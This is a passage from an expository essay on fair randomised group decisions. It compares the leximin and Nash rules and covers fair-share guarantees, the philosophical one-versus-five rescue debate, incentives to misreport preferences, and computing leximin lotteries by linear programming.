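The proof uses the earlier test for a leximin-best vector, in which no agent can gain unless someone who is no better off loses. Only the best vector passes. Suppose *u* passes and *v* is a different feasible vector. Somebody must lose in the move from *u* to *v*, since otherwise someone would gain without anyone losing. Let *m* be the lowest utility that any loser has in *u*. Nobody below *m* loses, and nobody below *m* gains either, because then someone no better off would have to lose. So *v* has all the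 entries of *u* below *m* and at least one more entry below *m*, which makes it leximin-worse.

A clone always has the same expected utility as the original agent, so adding one creates no new way to gain and removes nobody who would lose. The lottery that passed the test therefore still passes it.

Aziz and colleagues give a different argument, that copying an agent never changes how leximin ranks two vectors, but it sometimes does. For example, Ana and Ben's utility vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) tie, but if Ana has a clone, they become (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and leximin ranks the first higher. The number of people on each side can therefore affect the choice when a group has to pick a single outcome, but not when it can use any lottery.

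Moulin calls clone invariance a "fatal flaw". In practice, people may see no reason to vote. Leximin satisfies participation, which requires that nobody do better by abstaining. If Ana did better by abstaining, the lottery chosen without her would be leximin-best for the others and also better for her, so leximin would have chosen it even if she had voted. But leximin fails strict participation, which requires that voting make an agent better off unless they were already certain of a liked outcome. Any one of the five who like *a* can abstain and lose nothing. If all five reason this way, *a* gets no votes. Under the Nash rule, one abstention lowers the chance of *a* from 5/6 to 4/5.

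### What a group could claim

Aziz and colleagues consider three guarantees, each of which gives a group containing *s* of the *n* agents a claim to *s*/*n* of the decision.

| Guarantee | What it requires | Leximin | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous fair share | If the group's members have identical preferences, each has an expected utility of at least *s*/*n* | Fails | Meets |
| Average fair share | If the members all like some outcome, their expected utilities average at least *s*/*n* | Fails | Meets |
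| Core fair share | The group couldn't make some members better off, and none worse off, by choosing its own lottery with probability *s*/*n* and getting nothing otherwise | Fails | Meets |

Leximin fails the first guarantee for the five agents who like only *a*, since each gets 1/2 instead of 5/6. It can fail the other two even when no two agents are alike. In the club, members 1, 2 and 5 can all attend on Monday, although each has a different list of possible evenings. They are three fifths of the club, so average fair share entitles them to an average of 3/5. Leximin gives Monday and Thursday probability 1/2 each, so the three members average 1/2. They could also object under core fair share, because Monday with probability 3/5 would be better for all three. The Nash rule gives Monday 3/5 and Thursday 2/5.

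Average fair share doesn't rule out every such objection. Suppose agent 1 likes only *a*, agent 2 likes *a* and *b*, agent 3 likes only *b*, and agent 4 likes only *c*. Leximin gives each outcome probability 1/3, so the expected utilities are (1/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3), which satisfies average fair share. But the first three agents could divide their 3/4 share of the probability equally between *a* and *b*, which would give them 3/8, 3/4 and 3/8 and make all three better off.

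The Nash rule's guarantees follow from the inequality that identifies its choice. If *u* is the Nash vector and *v* is any feasible vector, the ratios *v*ᵢ/*u*ᵢ add up to at most *n*. A group of *s* people could object under core fair share only if each member's ratio were at least *n*/*s* and at least one member's were larger. The group's ratios alone would then add up to more than *n*, which is impossible.

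For average fair share, let *v* be the outcome that the whole group likes. Each member's ratio is then 1/*u*ᵢ, so the ratios average at most *n*/*s* within the group. The average of positive numbers is at least the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals, so the members' expected utilities average at least *s*/*n*.

### One life or five

Philosophers have argued about the same problem with lives at stake. Lawlor's *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* describes the case that John Taurek made famous in 1977. David needs all of a scarce drug to survive, while five others need only a fifth each. Taurek suggested tossing a coin, which gives all six an even chance. "Who among them could complain that I have done wrong?" he asked, in a passage that *Save the Five* quotes. He would also toss a coin to decide between saving one person and saving fifty.

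If survival is worth 1 and death 0, leximin selects the same coin toss, and clone invariance explains why having fifty people instead of five would make no difference. If there were no way to randomise, leximin would require saving the five, whereas some of Taurek's followers think it would be permissible to save either David or the five.

Others propose a lottery weighted by the number of people on each side. Frances Kamm suggested giving the five a chance of 5/6 and the one a chance of 1/6. Jens Timmermann proposed drawing one person's name and saving that person, along with anyone who can be saved at the same time. In *Fair Bias*, Segal (2004) shows that the Nash rule selects these same chances. He prefers to maximise the sum of the square roots of expected utilities, which is the case *r* = 1/2 of the family described earlier.

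His reason comes from another rescue case, in which a volcano is about to erupt on an island with 100 people at the north end and 50 at the south end. A boat can make only one trip, to one end, and the people there draw lots if it has too few seats. The table gives the probability that the boat goes north.

| Seats | Leximin | Nash | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
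| 75 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Segal argues that a larger boat should go north more often, because going south then wastes more seats. Under the Nash rule, the size of the boat makes no difference, and under leximin a larger boat goes north less often. With 75 seats, people in the north each have a 75 per cent chance of a place if the boat comes. To equalise everyone's chances, the probability *p* of going north must satisfy 0.75*p* = 1 − *p*, so *p* is 4/7, down from 2/3 with 50 seats. Everyone's chance of rescue rises from 1/3 to 3/7, but leximin keeps the chances equal rather than saving as many people as possible.

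In another of Segal's examples, one island has 1,000 survivors and 1,000 other islands have one survivor each. The boat has 1,000 seats and can visit only one island. Under the Nash rule, it goes to the large island with probability 1/2 and saves about 500 people on average. Under leximin, it goes to each island with probability 1/1,001 and saves about two people on average. Leximin roughly doubles each lone survivor's chance of rescue, but that chance is still less than one in a thousand.

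*Save the Five* defends saving the greater number with a case in which people don't know which group they are in. Suppose a die has already determined which of six people is alone on a small island, but nobody has seen the result. Sending the boat to the other five gives each of the six a 5/6 chance of survival, while sending it to the small island gives each a 1/6 chance. Leximin on expected utilities would save the five with certainty, because that is better for everybody. Once the names are known, leximin again selects a coin toss.

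Taurek had no objection to a policy of saving more people if everyone agreed to it in advance for this reason. A lifeboat service that adopts its rules before any emergency could therefore use leximin and still save the larger group. The argument is weaker when people already know which group they are likely to be in. David, for instance, may have known for years that he would need the whole dose.

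### Groups that overlap

Bradley, who argues for saving the greater number, attributes to Taurek the principle that each person should have the greatest chance of survival consistent with everyone else having the same chance. This principle can be disastrous when groups overlap. Hausman's *Constrained Fairness in Distribution* (2022) discusses an example in which a rescuer can save only one of four pairs: A and B, A and C, D and E, or D and F. A's chance is always the sum of B's and C's, so all six chances can be equal only if nobody has any chance. Leximin gives each pair a probability of 1/4, so A and D each have a 1/2 chance of survival and the others each have 1/4.

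Gerard Vong, who devised the example, argues in *Weighing Up Weighted Lotteries* (2020) that such cases require a new kind of weighted lottery. In another of his cases, a rescuer can save people 1 to 500, people 501 to 1,000, or people 2 to 999. Leximin requires a coin toss between the first two groups, because giving the third any probability would leave person 1 or person 1,000 with less than an even chance of rescue. Vong's lottery gives the third group a probability of about 96 per cent, and the Nash rule gives it 99.6 per cent.

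Hausman thinks the answer depends on what people are receiving. If the good is a life-saving medicine, the group should save the 998. If it is seats at a presidential inauguration, treating people equally may matter more than seating as many as possible. Aziz and colleagues similarly think leximin makes sense when a club has to provide important training to all its members, but that numbers should count when a city divides its budget or a broadcaster divides its airtime.

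*Fairness and randomness in decision-making* (Vredenburgh 2025) develops John Broome's view that people's chances should be proportional to their claims. On this view, fairness is one consideration among several, and may outweigh efficiency in allocating kindergarten places but probably not in deciding whom to send on a dangerous mission. Distinguishing cases this way makes leximin easier to defend for particular goods, but it also means that somebody has to decide when to use it.

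### A small loss against ninety-nine large gains

In the rescue cases, everyone has the same amount at stake. Leximin's priority for the worst-off is harder to accept when the stakes differ. Suppose outcome *a* gives each of 100 agents a utility of 0.11, while *b* gives agent 1 a utility of 0.10 and the other 99 agents 1 each. If *b* has probability *q*, agent 1's expected utility is 0.11 − 0.01*q*, and everyone else's is 0.11 + 0.89*q*. Agent 1's expected utility is never higher than the others', so leximin maximizes it by setting *q* to zero, which selects *a* with certainty. The other 99 agents each give up 0.89 so that agent 1 can have 0.01 more. The utilitarian and Nash rules both select *b* with certainty.

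Under the 0–1 normalisation, agent 1 has utility 1 from *a* and 0 from *b*, and the others have the reverse. Leximin then gives each outcome a probability of 1/2. On the original scale, this lottery has an expected utility of 0.105 for agent 1 and 0.555 for each of the others. This is less extreme, but only because the normalisation equates a loss of 0.01 with a gain of 0.89. Half the probability still goes to *a*, which, if the original scale was meaningful, is slightly better for one agent and far worse for the other 99.

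Defenders of leximin can reply that nobody experiences the total loss of 88.11. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that we should compare people's complaints one at a time. In his example, a man is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon would free him at once, however many people are watching.

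This reply supports Taurek's coin toss better than it supports choosing *a*. Each of the six people who need the drug has an equally strong complaint against getting a lower chance than the others. But in the 100-agent example, agent 1 can complain about losing 0.01, while each of the others can complain about losing 0.89. Agent 1's complaint is stronger only if being worse off matters more than any difference in what people stand to lose, which is the point in dispute.

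Comparing complaints one at a time may still allow the number of people to matter. In *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation*, Zhang (2024) argues that justifying choices to each individual can take numbers into account indirectly. For example, if a rescuer saves one person instead of two others, each of the two can ask why the rescuer would give up more lives for that person than for them.

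### Why moderate priority is hard to achieve

Many people would choose *b* in the 100-agent example and free the man in the transmitter room. In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne show how hard it is to make both choices consistently. Their first condition, which leximin fails, is that a small enough loss to one person shouldn't outweigh large enough gains to everyone else. Their second, which the utilitarian rule fails, is that a gain to a worst-off person should outweigh a small enough loss to each of the best-off, however many they are.

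The Nash rule fails it too. Suppose one agent's expected utility falls from 0.2 to 0.1, while those of 69 others rise from 0.99 to 1. The product of expected utilities increases, so the Nash rule ranks this as an improvement.

The two conditions conflict if we add replication invariance, which says that the ranking of two options shouldn't change when we copy the whole population any number of times. Suppose one poor person has 1 and one rich person has 10, and we think raising a poor person by 1 is worth taking 0.1 from any number of rich people. The following steps lead to a much stronger conclusion:

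1. Copy the pair 1,000 times. Raise one poor person from 1 to 2 by taking 0.1 from each of the 1,000 rich people.
2. Share that gain equally among all the poor, so that each has 1.001. By the Pigou–Dalton principle, this makes things no worse.
3. Repeat both steps until they have been done 50 times. The poor now have 1.05 each and the rich have 5.
4. By replication invariance, (1.05, 5) is at least as good as (1, 10) for the original pair.

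We began with a gain ten times as large as each person's loss and ended with a loss a hundred times as large as the gain. More copies would make the result as extreme as we like. Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) conclude in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* that anyone who accepts replication invariance and refuses to sacrifice the worst-off for tiny gains to the many must accept maximin. Sakamoto (2025) shows in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* that a stronger protection for poorer people, combined with anonymity and the Pareto principle, leads to leximin.

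This is probably the best reply to the 100-agent example, because it shows that rejecting leximin has a drawback too. But we can avoid the conclusion by giving up replication invariance. Fleurbaey and colleagues consider a ranking called the geometric Gini, which multiplies the best-off person's utility by 1, the next by 2, the next by 4, and so on, and adds the results. It selects *b* in the 100-agent example and satisfies both their conditions. However, it ranks (3, 10) above (5, 5), by 16 to 15, but with two copies of each person it ranks the equal distribution higher, by 75 to 66. It is hard to see why doubling the population should change which distribution is better.

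Sakamoto finds that the number of people who gain can also count as a proportion of the population. We can consistently say that large gains to, for instance, 90 per cent of people outweigh a small loss to one person, while still protecting the poorest person from being sacrificed for tiny gains to the rich. Replacing the percentage with a fixed number of people, such as a thousand, makes these claims inconsistent, even without replication invariance.

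### Giving larger groups more weight

The geometric Gini doesn't solve the problem of group size. When five agents like only *a* and a sixth likes only *b*, it still selects a fair coin, because the worst-off agent's weight is larger than all the other weights combined.

A direct remedy is to divide each agent's expected utility by the number of agents with the same preferences, then apply leximin to the results. In the five-against-one case, this sets *p*/5 equal to 1 − *p*, so *a* has probability 5/6. This rule always satisfies unanimous fair share, because letting a randomly drawn agent choose would give every group at least its proportional share.

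But the weights depend on the agents having identical preferences. If each of the five also likes some extra outcome that nobody else likes, they no longer form a group, and the probability of *a* falls back to 1/2. In the club, where no two members have the same preferences, the weights have no effect.

The Conditional Utilitarian rule, which Aziz and colleagues study, is less sensitive to such details. It gives each agent's 1/*n* share of the probability to the outcome with the most supporters among those the agent likes, splitting the share equally if several tie. The rule satisfies unanimous fair share and strict participation, but it isn't always efficient. In the club, it gives Monday 0.6, Tuesday 0.1, Wednesday 0.1 and Thursday 0.2. Splitting the weight on Tuesday and Wednesday equally between Monday and Thursday would raise the chance of member 5, who can attend only on Monday, from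 0.6 to 0.7 without changing anyone else's.

This waste can be large when there are many agents. Aziz and colleagues prove a bound on it, but for 1,000 agents the bound rules out only lotteries that would give everyone more than about 3.7 times as much expected utility. Random Priority also satisfies unanimous fair share and strict participation, but its total expected utility is never higher than the Conditional Utilitarian rule's.

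The Nash rule is efficient and satisfies all the group guarantees, but it loses much of leximin's protection for isolated agents, such as one person facing 99 who agree with each other. Random Priority gives that person the same small chance as the Nash rule does, and *Price of Fairness in Budget Division for Egalitarian Social Welfare* finds that Random Priority, like the Nash rule, guarantees only about 2/*n* of the highest possible minimum utility.

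Even with proportional chances, a rescuer may usually save only a few people. Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024), in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, consider 1,500 people divided into one group of 500 and 500 separate pairs. If everyone has an equal influence on the draw, the large group has a 1/3 chance, compared with 1/501 under leximin, but the rescuer still saves only two people two thirds of the time.

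## Can agents gain by misreporting their preferences?

Suppose agent 1 likes outcomes *a* and *b*, agent 2 likes only *b*, and agent 3 likes only *c*. Leximin gives *b* and *c* a probability of 1/2 each, so everyone has an expected utility of 1/2. If agent 1 claims to like only *a*, no two agents appear to agree, and leximin gives each outcome a probability of 1/3. Because agent 1 also likes *b*, the lie raises its chance of a liked outcome from 1/2 to 2/3. Agent 3's chance falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

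A rule is strategyproof if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Aziz and colleagues use this example to show that leximin isn't strategyproof. Agent 2 likes only *b*, so leximin has to give *b* some probability. Agent 1 can free ride on this by denying that it likes *b* and claiming a separate share of the probability for *a*.

The same lie can leave agent 1 worse off. If agents 2 and 3 both like *b* and *c*, leximin chooses *b* with certainty when everyone reports honestly. If agent 1 denies liking *b*, leximin chooses *a* with probability 1/2 and may choose *c* the rest of the time.

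### Honesty, efficiency and a minimum share

In 2005, Bogomolnaia and colleagues proved that no rule can be efficient and strategyproof and always give each of *n* agents a liked outcome with probability at least 1/*n*. The theorem covers rules that treat all agents alike and all outcomes alike, and it needs at least five agents and 17 outcomes. Leximin is such a rule, and it is efficient and guarantees 1/*n*, so some agent can sometimes gain by lying. Bogomolnaia and colleagues also conjectured that the conflict remains if the rule only has to give everyone some positive chance of a liked outcome.

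*Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof of this stronger claim for rules that treat all agents alike and all outcomes alike. The proof needs only five agents and four outcomes.

| Agent | Really likes | Reports when agent 5 lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | *a* |
| 2 | *a*, *c* | *a*, *c* |
| 3 | *a*, *d* | *a*, *d* |
| 4 | *b*, *c* | *b*, *c* |
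| 5 | *a*, *b* | *b*, *d* |

When all agents report honestly, exchanging the names of *b* and *c* only makes agents 2 and 5 trade places, so *b* and *c* must have the same probability. That probability is positive because agent 4 likes only *b* and *c*. Agent 5 dislikes *c*, so its expected utility is below 1.

After the lie, *c* and *d* are interchangeable in the same way and must have equal probability. If that probability were positive, moving *c*'s share to *a* and *d*'s to *b* would help agent 1 and, according to the reports, leave everyone else equally well off. An efficient rule therefore puts all the probability on *a* and *b*, the two outcomes that agent 5 actually likes. Under leximin, for instance, the lie raises agent 5's expected utility from 3/4 to 1.

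In an earlier presentation of the same work, Brandt, Brandl and colleagues (2021) proved the full conjecture for six or more agents and four or more outcomes, without assuming that the rule treats all agents alike or all outcomes alike. They used a computer to find the proof, which uses 386 combinations of preferences.

Duddy (2015), in *Fair sharing under dichotomous preferences*, considers guaranteeing every subgroup a fair chance that at least one of its members will like the outcome. A rule that treats all agents alike and all outcomes alike can offer this guarantee and be both efficient and strategyproof only if there are at most four agents or at most three outcomes. The Conditional Utilitarian rule is always strategyproof, and it is also efficient when there are at most four agents.

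### How much a lie can gain

Every efficient rule that protects individuals sometimes rewards lying, and under leximin the reward can be very large. Suppose 102 people must choose one venue for an outing from ten restaurants and ten cinemas. One hundred of them each like one restaurant and one cinema, with every possible pair occurring once. The other two are Ben, who likes only the first cinema, and Ana, who likes the first cinema and all ten restaurants.

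If everyone is honest, leximin gives each cinema a probability of 1/10 and the restaurants nothing, so everyone has a 1/10 chance of a place they like. If Ana instead claims to like only the first restaurant, leximin gives the first restaurant and the first cinema 1/11 each, and each of the other 18 places 1/22. Ana's real chance of a place she likes is then 13/22, or about 59 per cent.

Before the lie, the ten cinemas pleased everyone. After it, the first restaurant must also get a share of the probability. For everyone who likes neither the first restaurant nor the first cinema, the other nine restaurants would work as well as the other nine cinemas. Leximin splits the remaining probability between these two sets, and Ana likes one of them.

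With *m* outcomes, leximin gives every agent an expected utility of at least 1/*m*, so no agent can multiply theirs by more than *m* by misreporting. In their 2026 work on approximate strategyproofness, Aziz and colleagues prove that the largest possible gain grows in proportion to *m*. Under the Nash rule, by contrast, misreporting can at most double an agent's expected utility.

Their proof for the Nash rule uses two facts. The first is that when one agent joins a vote, the product of the others' expected utilities falls to no less than 1/*e* (about 37 per cent) of its previous value. From this they show that if we divide each other agent's expected utility after the lie by its honest value, the *n* − 1 ratios add up to more than *n* − 2. The second fact is the inequality that identifies the Nash rule's choice, which limits the sum of all *n* ratios to *n*. The liar's own ratio therefore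 cannot exceed 2.

No rule that maximises a sum of strictly concave functions of expected utility can keep the largest gain from lying below a factor of two. This applies to every rule in the family between the utilitarian rule and leximin, so none of these compromises can limit the gain more tightly than the Nash rule does. In experiments, Aziz and colleagues found that in almost every profile they tested, somebody could gain by lying under both leximin and the Nash rule, but the gains were much larger under leximin. These figures are for a liar who knows everyone else's preferences, which is more plausible in a small club than in a city.

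### Barring people from what they claim to dislike

In the opening example, agent 1 gains from lying only because it can still enjoy *b* after claiming to dislike it. If the group can bar agent 1 from *b*, lying gives it only the 1/3 chance of *a*, which is worse than the 1/2 it gets by reporting honestly. Aziz and colleagues call a rule excludable strategyproof if no agent can gain by lying when the group bars agents from outcomes they claim to dislike. They prove that leximin has this property.

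To see why, suppose agent 1 gains by lying even with this penalty. Moving from the honest lottery to the one chosen after the lie makes agent 1 better off, so by the earlier test for a leximin-best vector, it must hurt someone who was no better off than agent 1. Among those it hurts, let Carl be the one who ends up with the lowest expected utility.

Moving back from the lottery after the lie to the one before it makes Carl better off. The lottery after the lie was leximin-best for the reported preferences, so this move must hurt someone who had no more than Carl after the lie. That person can't be agent 1, because with exclusion agent 1's reported expected utility is at least as high as what agent 1 really gets, and Carl ended up below the level at which agent 1 started. So it is an honest agent, Dora, who gained from the lie. But then someone who was no better off than Dora before the lie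 must have lost from it and ended up with even less than Carl. This contradicts the choice of Carl.

Without exclusion, the step about agent 1 fails. After the lie in the opening example, agent 1's chance is 1/3 according to the reported preferences, but its real chance is 2/3. Agent 3 would gain from returning to the honest lottery. Among the agents with no more than agent 3, only agent 1 would appear to lose, because its reported chance would fall to zero.

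| Rule | Efficient | At least 1/*n* each | Strategyproof | Excludable strategyproof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional Utilitarian | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nash | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Bei, Lu and Suksompong (2021), in *Truthful Cake Sharing*, extend the result for leximin to groups that choose which hours to book a sports hall or conference room. Members may want any set of hours, and the group can afford only a fraction *α* of the total. Leximin then guarantees each of *n* members at least

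*α*/(*n* − (*n* − 1)*α*)

of the time they want. Suppose two people can book half the day, and one wants three quarters of it while the other wants the remaining quarter. Leximin gives each a quarter of the day, so the first gets one third of the time she wants, which is exactly the guarantee. Bei and colleagues prove that no truthful rule can guarantee more if it ignores where in the day the wanted hours fall. If the group can't exclude anyone, no efficient rule of this kind can be truthful and guarantee any positive fraction at all.

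They also find that the Nash rule makes the same choice as leximin when there are two agents, but that with more agents, some can gain by lying even if exclusion is possible and the only lie allowed is hiding things they like.

Exclusion doesn't harm honest people, since it applies only to outcomes they don't want. But the group has to be able to enforce it. A club can turn away a member who claimed to be busy on Thursdays, and a cable company can block a channel, but a broadcaster can't stop anyone with an aerial from watching. Enforcement can also seem petty. A member whose Thursday plans fall through would have to stay at home while the others meet, and if the club makes an exception, other members have a reason to lie about when they're free.

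### Private goods

With private goods, nobody has to enforce exclusion, because people who claim not to want a ticket don't receive one. In *Leximin Allocations in the Real World*, Kurokawa, Procaccia and Shah (2018) study the assignment of spare classrooms to charter schools. Each school needs a certain number of rooms in a single building that it finds acceptable, and has utility 1 if it gets them and 0 otherwise. They prove that leximin is efficient, gives each of *n* schools at least a 1/*n* chance of getting the rooms it needs, and is envy-free, meaning that no school prefers another's chances to its own. It is also group strategyproof, meaning that no group of schools can all gain by lying together.

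The proof relies on four conditions that also hold in some other problems, such as dividing computing resources among users who need them in fixed proportions.

| Condition | What it requires | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Convexity | The group can mix any two allocations | Every argument that improves a lottery by changing it slightly |
| Equality | Every agent has the same highest possible utility | The 1/*n* guarantee |
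| Shifting | The group can give one agent's share to another and leave the first with nothing | Envy-freeness |
| Optimal utilisation | No other preferences would get more utility from an agent's share than the agent does | Envy-freeness and group strategyproofness |

As with public outcomes, the 1/*n* guarantee follows from comparison with a random draw. Equality ensures that winning the draw is worth the same to everyone.

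To see why the leximin lottery is envy-free, suppose it made Ana prefer Ben's chances to her own. Optimal utilisation means that Ben gets at least as much from his share as Ana would, so he is better off than she is. Shifting and convexity allow the group to occasionally give Ben's share to Ana and leave Ben with nothing. If it did this rarely enough, Ana would gain and Ben would stay above her old level. Leximin would rank this new lottery higher, so Ana can't have envied Ben under the leximin lottery.

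Group strategyproofness follows from the argument about Carl and Dora, starting from whichever liar was worst off before the lie. Optimal utilisation again ensures that each liar's reported utility is at least as high as their real utility. For example, a school that falsely says it needs three rooms instead of two can't get more real utility from its assignment than its report implies.

When outcomes are public and open to everyone, leximin can reward lying even by a single agent, as the opening example shows. Such outcomes violate optimal utilisation, one of the conditions set by Kurokawa and colleagues, so their statement that the conditions cover any problem in which agents accept or reject each allocation is too broad.

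### Lies that help an accomplice

The group result rules out lies from which every liar gains, but not lies that help one member of the group and leave the others as they were. Suppose one person wants tickets 1 and 2, another wants tickets 3 and 4, and a third wants any one of the four. Each useful ticket adds 1 to a person's utility. Leximin gives the third person a ticket for certain, and the other two expect 1.5 tickets each. If the third person claims to want only ticket 1 or 2, that person still gets one for certain, but the second person now gets both tickets 3 and 4, and the first person's expectation falls to one ticket.

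The example is based on one in *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations* (2020), which proves that the problem extends beyond leximin. In settings of this kind, no randomised rule can prevent such favours if every allocation it might draw is Pareto efficient and envy-free up to one item.

The argument about Carl and Dora fails here because the third person doesn't gain. It works only if every liar ends up above Carl, and only liars who gain are certain to do so. Leximin does resist favours of this kind in the simplest assignment problem, where each agent wants one item and each item goes to one agent.

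Arbiv and Aumann (2022), in *Fair and Truthful Giveaway Lotteries*, find the same limit for lotteries in which organisers must admit whole groups or not at all. People in these lotteries can lie about who belongs with whom. Suppose there are ten places and groups of 9, 8, 5, 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1. Leximin gives the two smallest groups a chance of 3/8 each and the other six groups 1/4 each. If each group of five registers jointly with a group of four, there are three groups of nine, each leaving one place free. The chance of the person who came alone then rises from 3/8 to 3/4, the pair's chance falls from 3/8 to 1/4, and the four groups that lied still have 1/4 each.

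A single person can also gain by registering people who have no interest in the event. Suppose there are three places, one group of three and one person alone, so that leximin gives each a chance of 1/2. If the person alone registers two extra pairs, leximin admits the group of three and each pair with probability 1/3 each. There is room for the person alone alongside either pair, so their chance rises to 2/3.

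Arbiv and Aumann prove that no method of selecting a leximin lottery can prevent these two kinds of lie. They give a method that prevents lies from which every group involved gains, provided that any uninterested people register in a group with real members. Even this partial protection limits how many places a rule can fill. Suppose there are 100 places and 100 groups of 51. Only one group fits at a time, so some group has a chance of at most 1/100. If that group adds 49 uninterested people, the rule must not raise its chance, so the event is full at most one time in a hundred and otherwise has 51 visitors. Admitting the enlarged group every time would fill all 100 places.

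### Utilities between 0 and 1

Exclusion doesn't stop agents from exaggerating when their utilities can take values between 0 and 1. Suppose agent 1 values *a*, *c* and *b* at 1, 0.6 and 0, and agent 2 values them at 0, 0.6 and 1. Leximin selects *c* for certain, which gives each agent 0.6.

Now suppose agent 1 reports a utility of 0.5 for *c*. Agent 1 then appears worse off than agent 2 under *c*, so leximin adds some probability of *a* to compensate. If *a* has probability *p* and *c* has the rest, agent 1's reported expected utility is *p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) and agent 2's is 0.6(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 1/11. Agent 1's true expected utility is then

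1/11 × 1 + 10/11 × 0.6 = 7/11,

or about 0.64, and agent 2's falls to 6/11, or about 0.55.

The 0–1 normalisation doesn't prevent this lie, because agent 1 reports the best and worst outcomes truthfully. Barring agent 1 from *c* isn't an option either, because agent 1 reports liking it fairly well. As in the opening example, the liar's true expected utility is higher than the one calculated from the report, here 7/11 instead of 6/11.

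Agent 1 gains more by exaggerating more, up to a point. Reporting 0.41 for *c* raises its true expected utility to about 0.66. But at 0.39, the reported utilities from *c* add up to only 0.99, while those from *a* or *b* add up to 1. Any lottery that includes *c* then appears to leave someone below 0.5, so leximin selects a fair coin between *a* and *b*, which gives agent 1 only 0.5. Because a lie slightly larger than the best one backfires, agent 1 has to know agent 2's report quite precisely to find the best one.

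If both agents exaggerate, both can end up worse off. When each reports 0.45 for *c*, leximin again selects the fair coin, and each gets an expected utility of 0.5 instead of the 0.6 they would have got if both had been honest. Either agent would have got slightly more, about 0.52, by telling the truth while the other lied.

Agent 1 can also gain from the same kind of lie under the Nash rule. The rule still selects *c* for certain if agent 1 reports 0.5, but if agent 1 reports 0.45, it selects *a* with probability 1/11, which again raises agent 1's true expected utility to 7/11. Under the Nash rule, though, Aziz and colleagues' limit still applies, so no exaggeration can more than double an agent's expected utility.

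## How is a leximin lottery computed?

Once a group has its members' utilities on a common scale, it can find a leximin lottery by linear programming. This is a standard technique for maximising a weighted sum of variables when the limits on those variables are also weighted sums. Here the variables are the probability *x*(*s*) of each outcome *s* and a number *M*. The first program is to maximise *M* subject to

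Σₛ *x*(*s*)*u*ᵢ(*s*) ≥ *M* for every agent *i*,

with probabilities that are never negative and add up to one. The largest possible *M* is the highest level at which we can put the lowest expected utility. Some agents can't rise above it unless someone else falls below it. We fix those agents at *M*, then run a second program that maximises the lowest expected utility among the others while holding the fixed agents at their level. We repeat this until every agent is fixed.

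In the earlier three-agent example, *a* is worth (1, 0, 1), *b* is worth (0, 1, 1) and *c* is worth (0, 1, 0). Agents 1 and 2 can't both get more than 1/2, so the first program gives *M* = 1/2 and we fix both agents at that value. The second program then raises agent 3 to 1 by giving *b* the remaining 1/2 of the probability.

### Which agents to fix

An agent who gets exactly *M* in one solution may get more in another. In the first round, the software might return an even chance of *a* or *c*, which gives all three agents 1/2. If we then fixed all three utilities, we would stop at (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) and miss (1/2, 1/2, 1).

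A safe but slow test is to solve one more program for each agent whose expected utility is *M*, maximising it while keeping the other unfixed agents at *M* or above. In the example, the maximum is 1 for agent 3 and 1/2 for each of the other two.

In each round, at least one unfixed agent can't be raised above *M* without taking another unfixed agent below it. Otherwise, each unfixed agent would have a lottery that raised that agent above *M* and kept the other unfixed agents at *M* or higher. An equal mixture of these lotteries would put all of them above *M*, so *M* wouldn't have been the maximum. Each round therefore fixes at least one agent, and *n* agents need at most *n* rounds. Kurokawa and colleagues rely on this argument in their method for assigning classrooms.

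The argument works only if options can be mixed. If Ana and Ben must choose between (1, 0) and (0, 1) without a lottery, the highest possible lowest utility is 0, but either of them could have 1 instead, so there is nobody whose utility can be fixed at 0. *Efficient Approximation Methods for Lexicographic Max-Min Optimization* (2024) attributes this difficulty to the non-convexity of problems with separate, indivisible options.

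We can often identify stuck agents without solving extra programs. Give each agent a weight *w*ᵢ that is not negative, with the weights adding up to one. In the first round, the lowest expected utility can't exceed the weighted average of all the expected utilities, and no lottery has a higher weighted average than the best single outcome. So

*M* ≤ maxₛ Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*s*).

With weights (1/2, 1/2, 0), every outcome in the example has a weighted average of 1/2, which proves that no lottery can give everyone more than 1/2. Finding the weights that give the lowest bound is another linear program, the dual of the first. By the strong duality theorem, this bound equals the largest *M*. Most software returns these weights along with the lottery.

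An agent with a positive weight is certainly stuck, because if that agent had more than *M* while nobody had less, the weighted average would exceed *M*. An agent with zero weight may also be stuck, so Kurokawa and colleagues look for a "strictly complementary" solution, in which every stuck agent has a positive weight.

### Maximising sums of the lowest entries

Another method maximises the lowest expected utility, then the sum of the two lowest without reducing the lowest, then the sum of the three lowest without reducing either earlier result, and so on. The lowest utility is already at its maximum in the second step, so raising the sum of the two lowest raises the second-lowest. This method does not require identifying which agents' expected utilities cannot be raised further. In the three-agent example, the sums are 1/2, 1 and 2, which gives the sorted list (1/2, 1/2, 1).

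We use sums because mixing two lotteries can make the second-lowest entry smaller than in either. For example, Ana and Ben's two outcomes each have a second-lowest entry of 1, but a fair coin flip between them has 0.5. Linear programming can't maximise a quantity that behaves like this, but it can maximise the sum of the *t* lowest entries, because that sum is the smallest total that any *t* agents have. We could write one constraint for every set of *t* agents, but with 20 agents and *t* = 10 there are 184,756 such sets.

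Hartman and colleagues use a more compact form from a 2006 paper by Ogryczak and Śliwiński. The sum of the *t* lowest entries of a vector *u* is the largest value, over all numbers *y*, of

*ty* − Σᵢ max(0, *y* − *u*ᵢ).

For expected utilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and *t* = 2, setting *y* to 0.6 gives 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.7, which is the sum of the two smallest utilities, 0.2 and 0.5. Setting *y* to 0.4 or to 1 gives only 0.6. Each sum now needs only *n* + 1 extra variables, one for *y* and one for each agent's shortfall below it.

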